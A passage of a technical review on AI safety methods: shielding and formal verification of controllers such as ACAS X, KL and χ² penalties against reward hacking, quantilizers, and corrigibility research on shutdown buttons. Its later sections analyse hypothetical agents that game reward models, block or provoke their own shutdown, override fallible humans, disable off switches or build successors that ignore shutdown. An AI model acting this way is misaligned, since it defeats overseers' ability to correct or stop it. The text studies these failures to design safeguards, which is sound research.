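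The system model may itself be learned from data. Kwiatkowska describes controllers whose model of the environment is a Bayesian neural network, which predicts a range of outcomes and their probabilities. The proof bounds the probability, according to that network, of reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. If the recorded data contain no icy roads, the network may be badly wrong about ice, and then the bound would be wrong too.

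### Shielding

A developer can add a separate component, called a shield, that blocks a learned policy's unsafe actions, instead of proving that the policy itself is safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment before training starts. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step".

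The example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. The learner's task is to save energy, but it starts with no information about how the water level affects the heater's consumption.

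The algorithm treats the problem as a game with 602 states. At each step, the environment may do anything the model allows, and the controller chooses an action. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can stay safe for ever. These states form an invariant set, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of it. For instance, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. From 93, three seconds of inflow could raise the level to 99, but from 94 it could reach 100.

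The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. The shield has to stay in place after training, because the learner may have come to rely on its corrections.

A shield needs limits on how the environment can respond to each action and a sensor that tells it the current state, but it doesn't need any information about how the policy works or what its goal is. In the tank, those limits are the flow rates, and the shield can ignore the heater. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, which is more than the model allows, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow within three seconds. In Alshiekh and colleagues' proof, the shield's guarantee explicitly ends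 once the environment does something the model rules out.

### The analysis of ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for airliners, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. It tells pilots how to change their vertical speed, but never to turn. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks described earlier, it uses a huge table of scores, which a computer optimised to prevent near collisions without disturbing pilots too often. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

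The table is far too large for anyone to verify directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, instead worked out when each piece of advice is safe, and then compared the results with the table. Their model assumes that:

- both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed and direction
- the other aircraft, called the intruder, also keeps a constant vertical speed
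- the pilot follows the advice within a set delay, accelerating at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed

Suppose the aircraft is climbing at speed v when the pilot receives advice to climb at u or faster. If the pilot responds at once with the minimum acceleration a, the height gained after t seconds is

vt + at²/2 until the aircraft reaches speed u, and ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that.

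A pilot who obeys is always at or above this path. An intruder is therefore in the safe region if it would always be more than 100 feet below the path or more than 500 feet to the side.

For example, suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other at 1,000 feet per second. One pilot receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and obeys immediately. That pilot's aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, so the advice is safe if the two aircraft are more than about 6,050 feet apart when the pilot receives it.

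Jeannin and colleagues proved the general result in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions. They also proved that a second formula, which does not refer to future times, describes the same regions. A computer can check this formula with simple arithmetic, so a follow-up study, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), could test every point in the table.

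The table below counts the points where ACAS X gave advice outside the safe region although other advice would have been inside it.

| Comparison | Points checked | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on encounters, immediate response | 4.46 million | 32,782 (0.7%) |
| All directions, three-second delay | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| All directions, allowing a later correction | 648.6 billion | 32–899 million (at most 0.14%) |

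In one counterexample, the airliner was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder was 1,200 feet above it, descending at the same rate. They would have crossed altitudes well before they met. ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb, and levelling off would have caused a near collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

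In another case, ACAS X gave no advice. The intruder was 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. Immediate advice to descend would have prevented a near collision, but if the pilot climbed during the next second, later advice to descend would come too late.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X, which sometimes waits on purpose to avoid disturbing the pilot, would have corrected its advice later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore proved the safety of new regions that allow for one later correction. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly pilots respond and how sharply they might accelerate.

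In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. ACAS X advised the pilot to keep descending. Even its strongest later advice, to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, would not have avoided the intruder, but climbing would have. The remaining cases are not necessarily all dangerous, because Jeannin and colleagues proved that advice inside the regions is safe but did not prove that advice outside them is unsafe.

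The analysis is also incomplete. It assumes that ACAS X has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, and that there is only one intruder, which doesn't react. It leaves out the corrections ACAS X makes for nearby ground. Between the points in its table, ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points, and the blend can favour advice that doesn't score best at any of them.

In their review, Newcomb and Ochoa describe how Genin and colleagues (2021) checked a neural network that controls vertical speed across whole regions of states, not only at individual points. They divided the critical states into small boxes, calculated a safe range of commands for each box, and used an SMT solver to check that the network's command always stayed within that range. This produced a map showing which boxes were proved safe and which might not be.

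Pilots and intruding aircraft can still break a proof's assumptions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and TCAS, the system that ACAS X replaces, gave conflicting instructions. A proof that assumes the pilot obeys the system doesn't cover a pilot who obeys the air traffic controller instead. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later modelled encounters between aircraft as games, which suits an intruder that makes its own decisions.

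### Checking the model during operation

A system can monitor its surroundings and switch to a cautious fallback when something happens that its model doesn't allow. The warehouse robot can calculate each push, w, from two successive positions, x and x′, using w = x′ − 0.9x. On the sloping floor, the first push it calculates is 0.2, while the model allows at most 0.05. A monitor could stop the robot at 0.65 metres, three seconds before it would have hit the shelf.

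Switching to a fallback works only if the first sign of trouble comes early enough. A single push of 0.6 would take the robot from 0.5 to 1.05 metres before the monitor could respond. The fallback must also be safe in situations that the model doesn't describe. If the water in the tank rises from 93 to 96 litres in a second, the flow is faster than the model allows. Closing the valve at once would prevent an overflow but break the three-second rule.

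Some failures don't show up in the data. Suppose the robot's sensor always reads 0.6 metres too far to the left. The controller steers by these readings, so they still follow the equation x′ = 0.9x + w exactly, and the monitor raises no alarm. The robot's true position can reach 1.1 even though the readings stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

Camera-based systems make this problem worse because a learned component must infer the state. Newcomb and Ochoa describe Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones and has a safety proof in the same logic as the ACAS X analysis. It locates nearby objects with a detector trained on a handful of labelled images. If the detector misses an object, the proof applies to a scene without that object.

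Monitors can also check for unfamiliar inputs. One design in the same review records which neurons are active on the training data and warns when a new input produces a different pattern. This monitor can raise many false alarms in real use, which might lead an operator to ignore it or switch it off.

Another approach is to keep correcting the model. Kwiatkowska describes a robot whose shield is rebuilt as it moves through a crowd. The robot predicts where each pedestrian will walk, adds a safety margin based on how wrong its predictions have been, and avoids the resulting areas. This guarantees only that the probability of a violation stays below a limit, because any pedestrian may still do something unexpected.

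In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue that existing methods can't provide provable guarantees for learned components in open environments such as city streets. They propose statistical guarantees instead, such as using records of a system's operation to estimate how likely it is to run for the next hour without failure. This doesn't require equations describing the street, but it relies on the next hour being similar to the recorded ones.

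## Penalising distance from a trusted model

The controllers in the previous section had safety rules that someone could write down, such as keeping two aircraft apart. Nobody has a rule like that for a language model's answers, so developers train the model to raise a proxy reward and penalise it for moving too far from a model they already trust.

### The penalty and its purpose

The training looks for the policy π that maximises

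E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0)

where E[r] is the average proxy reward, π0 is the trusted starting model (the base policy), and β sets the strength of the penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, r comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how different two policies are. Its formula is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π0(x)), summed over all possible outputs x

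and its unit is the nat. If π always gives an answer that π0 gives one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. If π ever gives an answer that π0 never gives, the divergence is infinite.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty as mainly a way to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. The reward model learned from answers similar to π0's, so it should be fairly accurate for those. For answers less like π0's, a high score may only reflect an error. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

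*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best policy π(x) as proportional to π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β), where π0 is the trusted model, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose π0 gives an answer with reward 1 90% of the time and an answer with reward 2 the other 10%. The best policy gives the second answer 23% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

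The formula works only if the average of exp(r/β) under π0 is finite.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward r as V + X, where V is what people want and X is the error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that X exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. With a heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(r/β) can be infinite, however large β is.

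For example, let P(X > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1. Under π0, errors above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹². Now take a policy that produces those outputs with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves like π0. Its divergence from π0 is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats

Each of those outputs scores about a million or more, so the average score rises by at least about 1,000. Using rarer outputs makes the same gain cheaper, or a larger gain possible:

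| Errors used | New probability | Cost in nats | Rise in average score, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 10⁶ | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| above 10⁹ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 1,000 |
| above 10¹² | 0.000001 | 0.00004 | 1,000,000 |

The policy can therefore gain any amount of proxy reward while its divergence from the trusted model stays arbitrarily close to zero, so a larger β doesn't help. If V has a light tail, it can barely improve at such a small divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

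They prove that such policies exist, but training might not find one. A language model can produce only finitely many outputs of limited length, so the errors in scoring them are bounded and can resemble a heavy tail only up to that bound. An output with a probability of 10⁻¹² is also unlikely to appear during training. Kwa and colleagues think the problem is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value. The policy can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme while its ordinary answers get worse.

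Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail but can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses have heavy tails. If the reward stops falling once losses reach some limit, the agent has no reason to avoid larger losses.

### Light tails and real reward models

The penalty works much better when errors have light tails. Suppose V and X are independent, and under π0 each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best policy raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5, the score rises by 4, half of which is real improvement, and the divergence from π0 is 4 nats. With a divergence of 0.02 nats, the score could rise by at most 0.28.

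Kwa and colleagues state more generally that if V and X have light tails and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as β approaches 0. Their proof is circular, because one step assumes that this average becomes infinite. The theorem also omits the condition that V and X are independent, which they mention later. Even with that condition, the theorem fails for some tails that they count as light. For example, if P(X > t) = e^(−t), no best policy exists when β is 1 or less.

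The result does hold if V and X are independent and their tails shrink faster than every exponential, as a bell curve's do. Then exp((V + X)/β) splits into one factor for V and one for X, and the factor for V alone raises V's average without limit.

Independence matters because an error can be unbiased and still ruin the result. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a bell curve, and the error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where its standard deviation is 2. Keeping only outputs with extremely high scores yields mostly mediocre outputs with large positive errors, because these are far more common than excellent outputs. Kwa and colleagues say that the average of V approaches 0 as the required score rises. It actually approaches 1, because mediocre outputs with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach that score, but the selected outputs are still mostly mediocre, as they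 argue.

To see which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which have 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it for 1% of answers would be 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. At the same distance, a policy could produce only the top-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers.

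This suggests that heavy tails were not a serious problem for these two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the errors could depend on quality even if the scores are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found true performance falling as the divergence grew.

### Staying close to an imitator

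The base policy is usually a network trained to imitate people, and the people are the ones whose behaviour developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to such an imitator doesn't ensure staying close to the people. (This is Michael Cohen, who did not work on randomised smoothing.)

Suppose a careful engineer would never delete a company's backups, but an imitator of the engineer gives doing so a probability of 0.001 because it has seen too little data to rule it out. The divergence from the engineer to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator looks like a very close match. If a policy is penalised for its divergence from the imitator, one that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the engineer is infinite. A policy that always deletes the backups receives a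 penalty of 6.9 nats.

More data might be expected to solve this, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it would help very little, even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the person's past actions, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well.
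2. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the arrival of the year 2030. Write a second program that copies the first until the event happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward.
3. Before the event, both programs make the same predictions, so the data can't favour either. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. After the event, a policy that follows the second program has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

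The second program can be short because an instruction to maximise the total reward takes little code. If it needs 100 extra bits, the switch adds at most about 69 nats to the distance, however long the policy then runs. The amount of data matters only because more data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events keep happening for the first time, and that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

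The argument assumes that the policy is capable enough to earn nearly maximal reward, and it matters for safety only if earning that much reward is dangerous. No computer can run the ideal imitator, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to language models.

Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The policy earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. The base policy was also Mixtral, and the trained policy's total divergence from it could not exceed 10 or 20 nats in each 256-token conversation.

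With a limit of 20 nats on its divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of this divergence came at the start, because once a conversation contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it moved towards silence less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat teacher.

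A policy 10 nats from the imitator can always produce a pattern that the imitator produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent throughout, so they conclude the policy was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. They had no direct measure of how real teachers behave. The experiment supports their claim that a policy can steer an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour while incurring only a small penalty, but it doesn't test whether dangerous ways of earning reward are simple.

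They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to deleting the backups, and 0.8, 0.9 and 1 to keeping them. The cautious imitator deletes them with probability 0, keeps them with probability 0.8, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

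If the set contains the correct model, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. Enlarging the set can make the chance that it always contains the correct model as high as one likes, but it also leads to more requests for help. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

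The cautious imitator does not solve the problem of heavy tails. If the trusted person makes a mistake that receives a huge false score one time in a trillion, a policy can make that mistake one time in a thousand and still be only about 0.02 nats from the trusted person's behaviour.

### Quantilizers

Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance, such as total variation distance, can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues point out that only actions that maximise the reward become more likely under a limit on this distance. With a limit of 1%, a policy could take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if π0 never would.

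Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how many times more likely any action can become. Her q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that if q is 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base policy. This limit applies to any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, even one nobody has identified, as long as it is never negative.

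This rules out the heavy-tailed example above. With q = 0.001, errors above one million would have a probability of at most one in a billion, instead of one in a thousand. But a quantilizer can still be useless. Choosing from the top fraction amounts to keeping only outputs above a certain score, a method Kwa and colleagues also analysed. If the error is independent of V and its tail is heavy enough compared with V's, the average of V falls back to the base policy's average as q approaches 0.

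If the imitator is the base policy, the guarantee is also relative to the imitator. When the imitator deletes the backups one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could delete them as often as one time in ten. However, the imitator's extremely rare mistakes stay rare, which a limit on KL divergence does not ensure.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions separately, a sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. Ranking complete plans avoids this, but then the base policy has to supply them.

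*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also shows that the guarantee depends on limiting the benefits that the proxy misses. Without this limit, large hidden benefits in people's demonstrations can offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer might keep only the harmful actions. Pure imitation is then the only strategy with a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, using networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations. The quantilizers achieved better true scores than ordinary reward maximisers in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one, a simulated hopping robot, at q = 0.01. The theory gave a guarantee only for video pinball, where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

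A quantilizer might also build a system that isn't a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that it has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or creates a successor. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if the base policy rarely does so. This depends on the base policy recognising such a handover in any form. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

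### Penalties based on χ² divergence

A compromise is to penalise the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π(x)²/π0(x) − 1

which grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare outputs common. The policy that gained 1,000 points for 0.02 nats has a χ² divergence of about one million.

To compare the methods, take a disaster that the base policy causes one time in a billion. Each limit in the table is just loose enough to allow a quantilizer with q = 0.135.

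| Limit | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 2 nats | 1 in 9 |
| χ² divergence of at most 6.4 | 1 in 12,500 |
| No action more than 7.4 times as likely | 1 in 135 million |

A limit on χ² divergence bounds the average proxy reward whenever the reward's variance is finite, because the average can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations. This covers many heavy tails but not all. The tail 1/t² is a borderline case with infinite variance, but if no error exceeds a trillion, a χ² divergence of 0.02 lets the average rise by only about 1 point. With the heavier tail 1/t^1.5, a policy can gain more than 1,000 points at the same divergence by making errors above 10¹⁶ more likely.

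χ² divergence also makes it expensive to exploit an imitator's rare mistakes. The switch that needed 100 extra bits costs at most 69 nats of KL divergence, but its χ² divergence could be as high as 10³⁰. Common mistakes remain cheap, and a policy that copies a flawed imitator exactly still has no penalty.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. If training raises the average proxy reward by G standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

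(G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ

standard deviations. With ρ = 0.9, χ² = 1 and G = 0.8, it rises by at least 0.4.

The bound requires an accurate value of ρ, but rare disasters can make estimates of it inaccurate. A disaster that lowers the true reward by a million points and happens one time in a billion adds about 1,000 to the variance of that reward, but a sample of a million actions would almost certainly miss it. The result also compares the trained policy only with the base policy, not with the people an imitator copies.

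Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far the new policy diverges from the trusted one in both the situations it reaches over time and the actions it takes there. Ordinary KL penalties compare only the actions chosen in each situation. The choice of measure matters for a simulated insulin pump, where slightly smaller doses can gradually lead to very unhealthy glucose levels. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two approaches are equivalent.

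The table shows the true reward after training, where higher is better. Each result uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer normally couldn't measure.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
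| Insulin pump (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that happened without a penalty. χ² had a large advantage over KL for the insulin pump, but for the language model its advantage was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The language model experiment used a larger reward model in place of people's true preferences.

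χ² penalties can also help when the main problem is a shortage of data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, a paper revised in 2025, change one line of a common method that trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They prove that the result can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well. The proof assumes that true rewards lie in a fixed range, so it doesn't address rewards with unlimited tails.

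### Tests with heavier tails in 2026

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence at order 1 and a logarithm of χ² divergence at order 2. For orders above 1, they prove that a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the proxy reward if the reward's chance of exceeding t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some positive K and θ. The theorem covers many heavy tails, but not tails that shrink like 1/t².

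They tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. To create heavy tails, they raised the reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. They then scored the answers with a stronger reward model not used in training. Under the KL penalty, the scores from this stronger model rose and then collapsed as the language model moved away from its starting point. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, the scores generally rose and levelled off.

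A second experiment trained a model to find strings of tokens that fool a reward model, so the extreme scores came from the reward model's own flaws. Ratings from another reward model again fell under the KL penalty and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. However, Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout. Because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, the higher-order penalties were also stronger, which may explain part of the difference.

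### Alternatives that change the reward or the training

Some researchers have dropped the distance penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead penalises steep gradients, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the weights have less effect. This method beat the KL penalty in most of the paper's tests, and had a clear advantage when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, periodically resetting the reference model worked slightly better than penalising gradients.

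Another approach is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to a system that writes several answers and picks the one with the highest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, keep the KL penalty but replace the single score r with a range of possible scores and their probabilities. The cautious version of their formula gives each answer an effective reward of

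−β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average is over the possible scores. If an answer is equally likely to deserve 0 or 10, its effective reward at β = 1 is 0.69, well below the average of 5. Replacing the 10 with a million leaves the result at 0.69, so a huge but doubtful score gains almost nothing. The formula can't correct an error about which the reward model is certain: if it gives a score of one million with no uncertainty, the effective reward is also one million.

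## Making an agent accept being switched off

If a trained policy turns out to be harmful despite the penalties in the previous section, people can try to switch it off. But even without any instinct for survival, an AI that pursues a goal over time may have a reason to stop them, because it will usually achieve less of the goal once it is off.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They ask for a utility function that meets five requirements:

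1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any other agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements. They advise against simply adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would then have a reason to look for manipulation that the penalties don't cover.

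### Utility indifference

Suppose an agent's normal utility is the number of boxes it packs, and it expects to pack 100 if nobody switches it off. There is a 50% chance that someone will press its off button. The agent can block the button, but this takes as long as packing one box. Its designers give it a fixed utility c for shutting down when someone presses the button.

If c is 0, leaving the button alone is worth 50 on average and blocking it is worth 99, so the agent blocks it. If c is 200, the agent would rather be switched off, so it gains by pressing the button. Soares and colleagues point out that this can be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that people will press it.

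Setting c to 100 removes both incentives, but if a new conveyor belt later raises the expected output to 150 boxes, the agent again has an incentive to block the button.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to whether people destroy it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, a correction term adjusts the payment automatically. Let UN be the normal utility and US a utility that rewards shutting down properly. After taking an action a, the agent receives

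- UN if nobody presses the button
- US + f(a) if someone does

where f(a) = E[UN | not pressed, a] − E[US | pressed, a].

The second part of f cancels what the agent expects to get from US, and the first part replaces it with what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent's expected utility is therefore the same whether or not someone presses the button. In the example, f rises by 50 when the new conveyor belt arrives. The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, because f depends only on the agent's earlier action and can't affect what the agent does next.

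| Requirement | Does utility indifference meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Yes |
| No incentive to prevent the press | Partly: the agent won't pay just to make a press less likely, but may stop presses that would follow good news |
| No incentive to cause the press | Partly: the agent may arrange for a press to follow bad news |
| Build only agents that obey shutdown commands | No |
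| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Yes, but the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button |

The fourth requirement fails because the correction term also compensates the agent for shutting down badly. Suppose the agent writes the software for the conveyor belt, and making the belt stop when someone presses the button would mean one fewer box. If the belt kept running after a shutdown, US might fall by a million, but f would rise by the same amount. The agent therefore leaves out the stop command to avoid losing the box. Soares and colleagues prove that it won't give up anything, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down.

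The problem with good and bad news arises because the agent judges each action by what happens if nobody presses the button. In an example from the same paper, a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected utility is 10. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might solve this. They considered the fourth requirement harder, because the compensation that causes the failure is central to the method.

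In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman later designed a safety layer that gives an agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. Holtman proves that it works in a large set of simulated worlds, but not in "hostile universes", which may contain forces strong enough to break it.

All these proposals also need a definition of shutting down. If an agent is running a building site, stopping every machine at once could leave a crane's load hanging over people. If the agent may keep running until the site is safe, someone has to specify how long that can take and what it may do in the meantime.

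### The off-switch game

Utility indifference makes an agent neutral about the button, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives its agent a reason to leave the button alone. The agent tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what the human wants. It can carry out its plan without permission, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

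Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, but the agent doesn't.

- Acting without permission is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains by doing so if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad, so it defers.

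If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

This is more than 2 only while p is below 0.4. For these payoffs, the agent defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent would be acting alone. An agent that is 95% sure its plan is good will override anyone who makes mistakes more than 5% of the time. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the agent learns what people want, and it can disappear while the agent is still sometimes wrong.

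An agent can sometimes be right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead an overconfident agent to ignore a competent adult. Designers could keep the agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful, especially if it had many options to choose from.

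*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirmed for several models of imperfect humans that an agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

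Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that, in their game, the agent can learn about the plan's value only from the human's decision. If it had another way to learn this, it could disable the switch first and investigate afterwards. In the example, an agent that could learn the plan's true value without losing anything would earn 6 and would not need to ask anyone.

### Programming errors and unequal information

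The agent in the off-switch game is uncertain about what the human wants, but it has a correct list of the possibilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when that list contains a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game.)

In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that only the human knows. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the agent calculates the risky plan's possible values as 2 and 54. Both are better than shutting down, which is worth 0, so nothing the agent learns from the human's instructions can persuade it to stop. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which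 outweighs everything the human can gain in the others.

Carey then makes the agent shut down automatically when told to, whatever it has calculated. The human can now ask for the safe plan and shut down any agent that chooses the risky one, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the agent can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work, the faulty version takes that route and the human loses again.

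A simple form of utility indifference compensates the agent for being shut down. This helps only if avoiding the button would reduce the agent's utility. An agent that could make a small gain by reusing the button's parts would dismantle the button.

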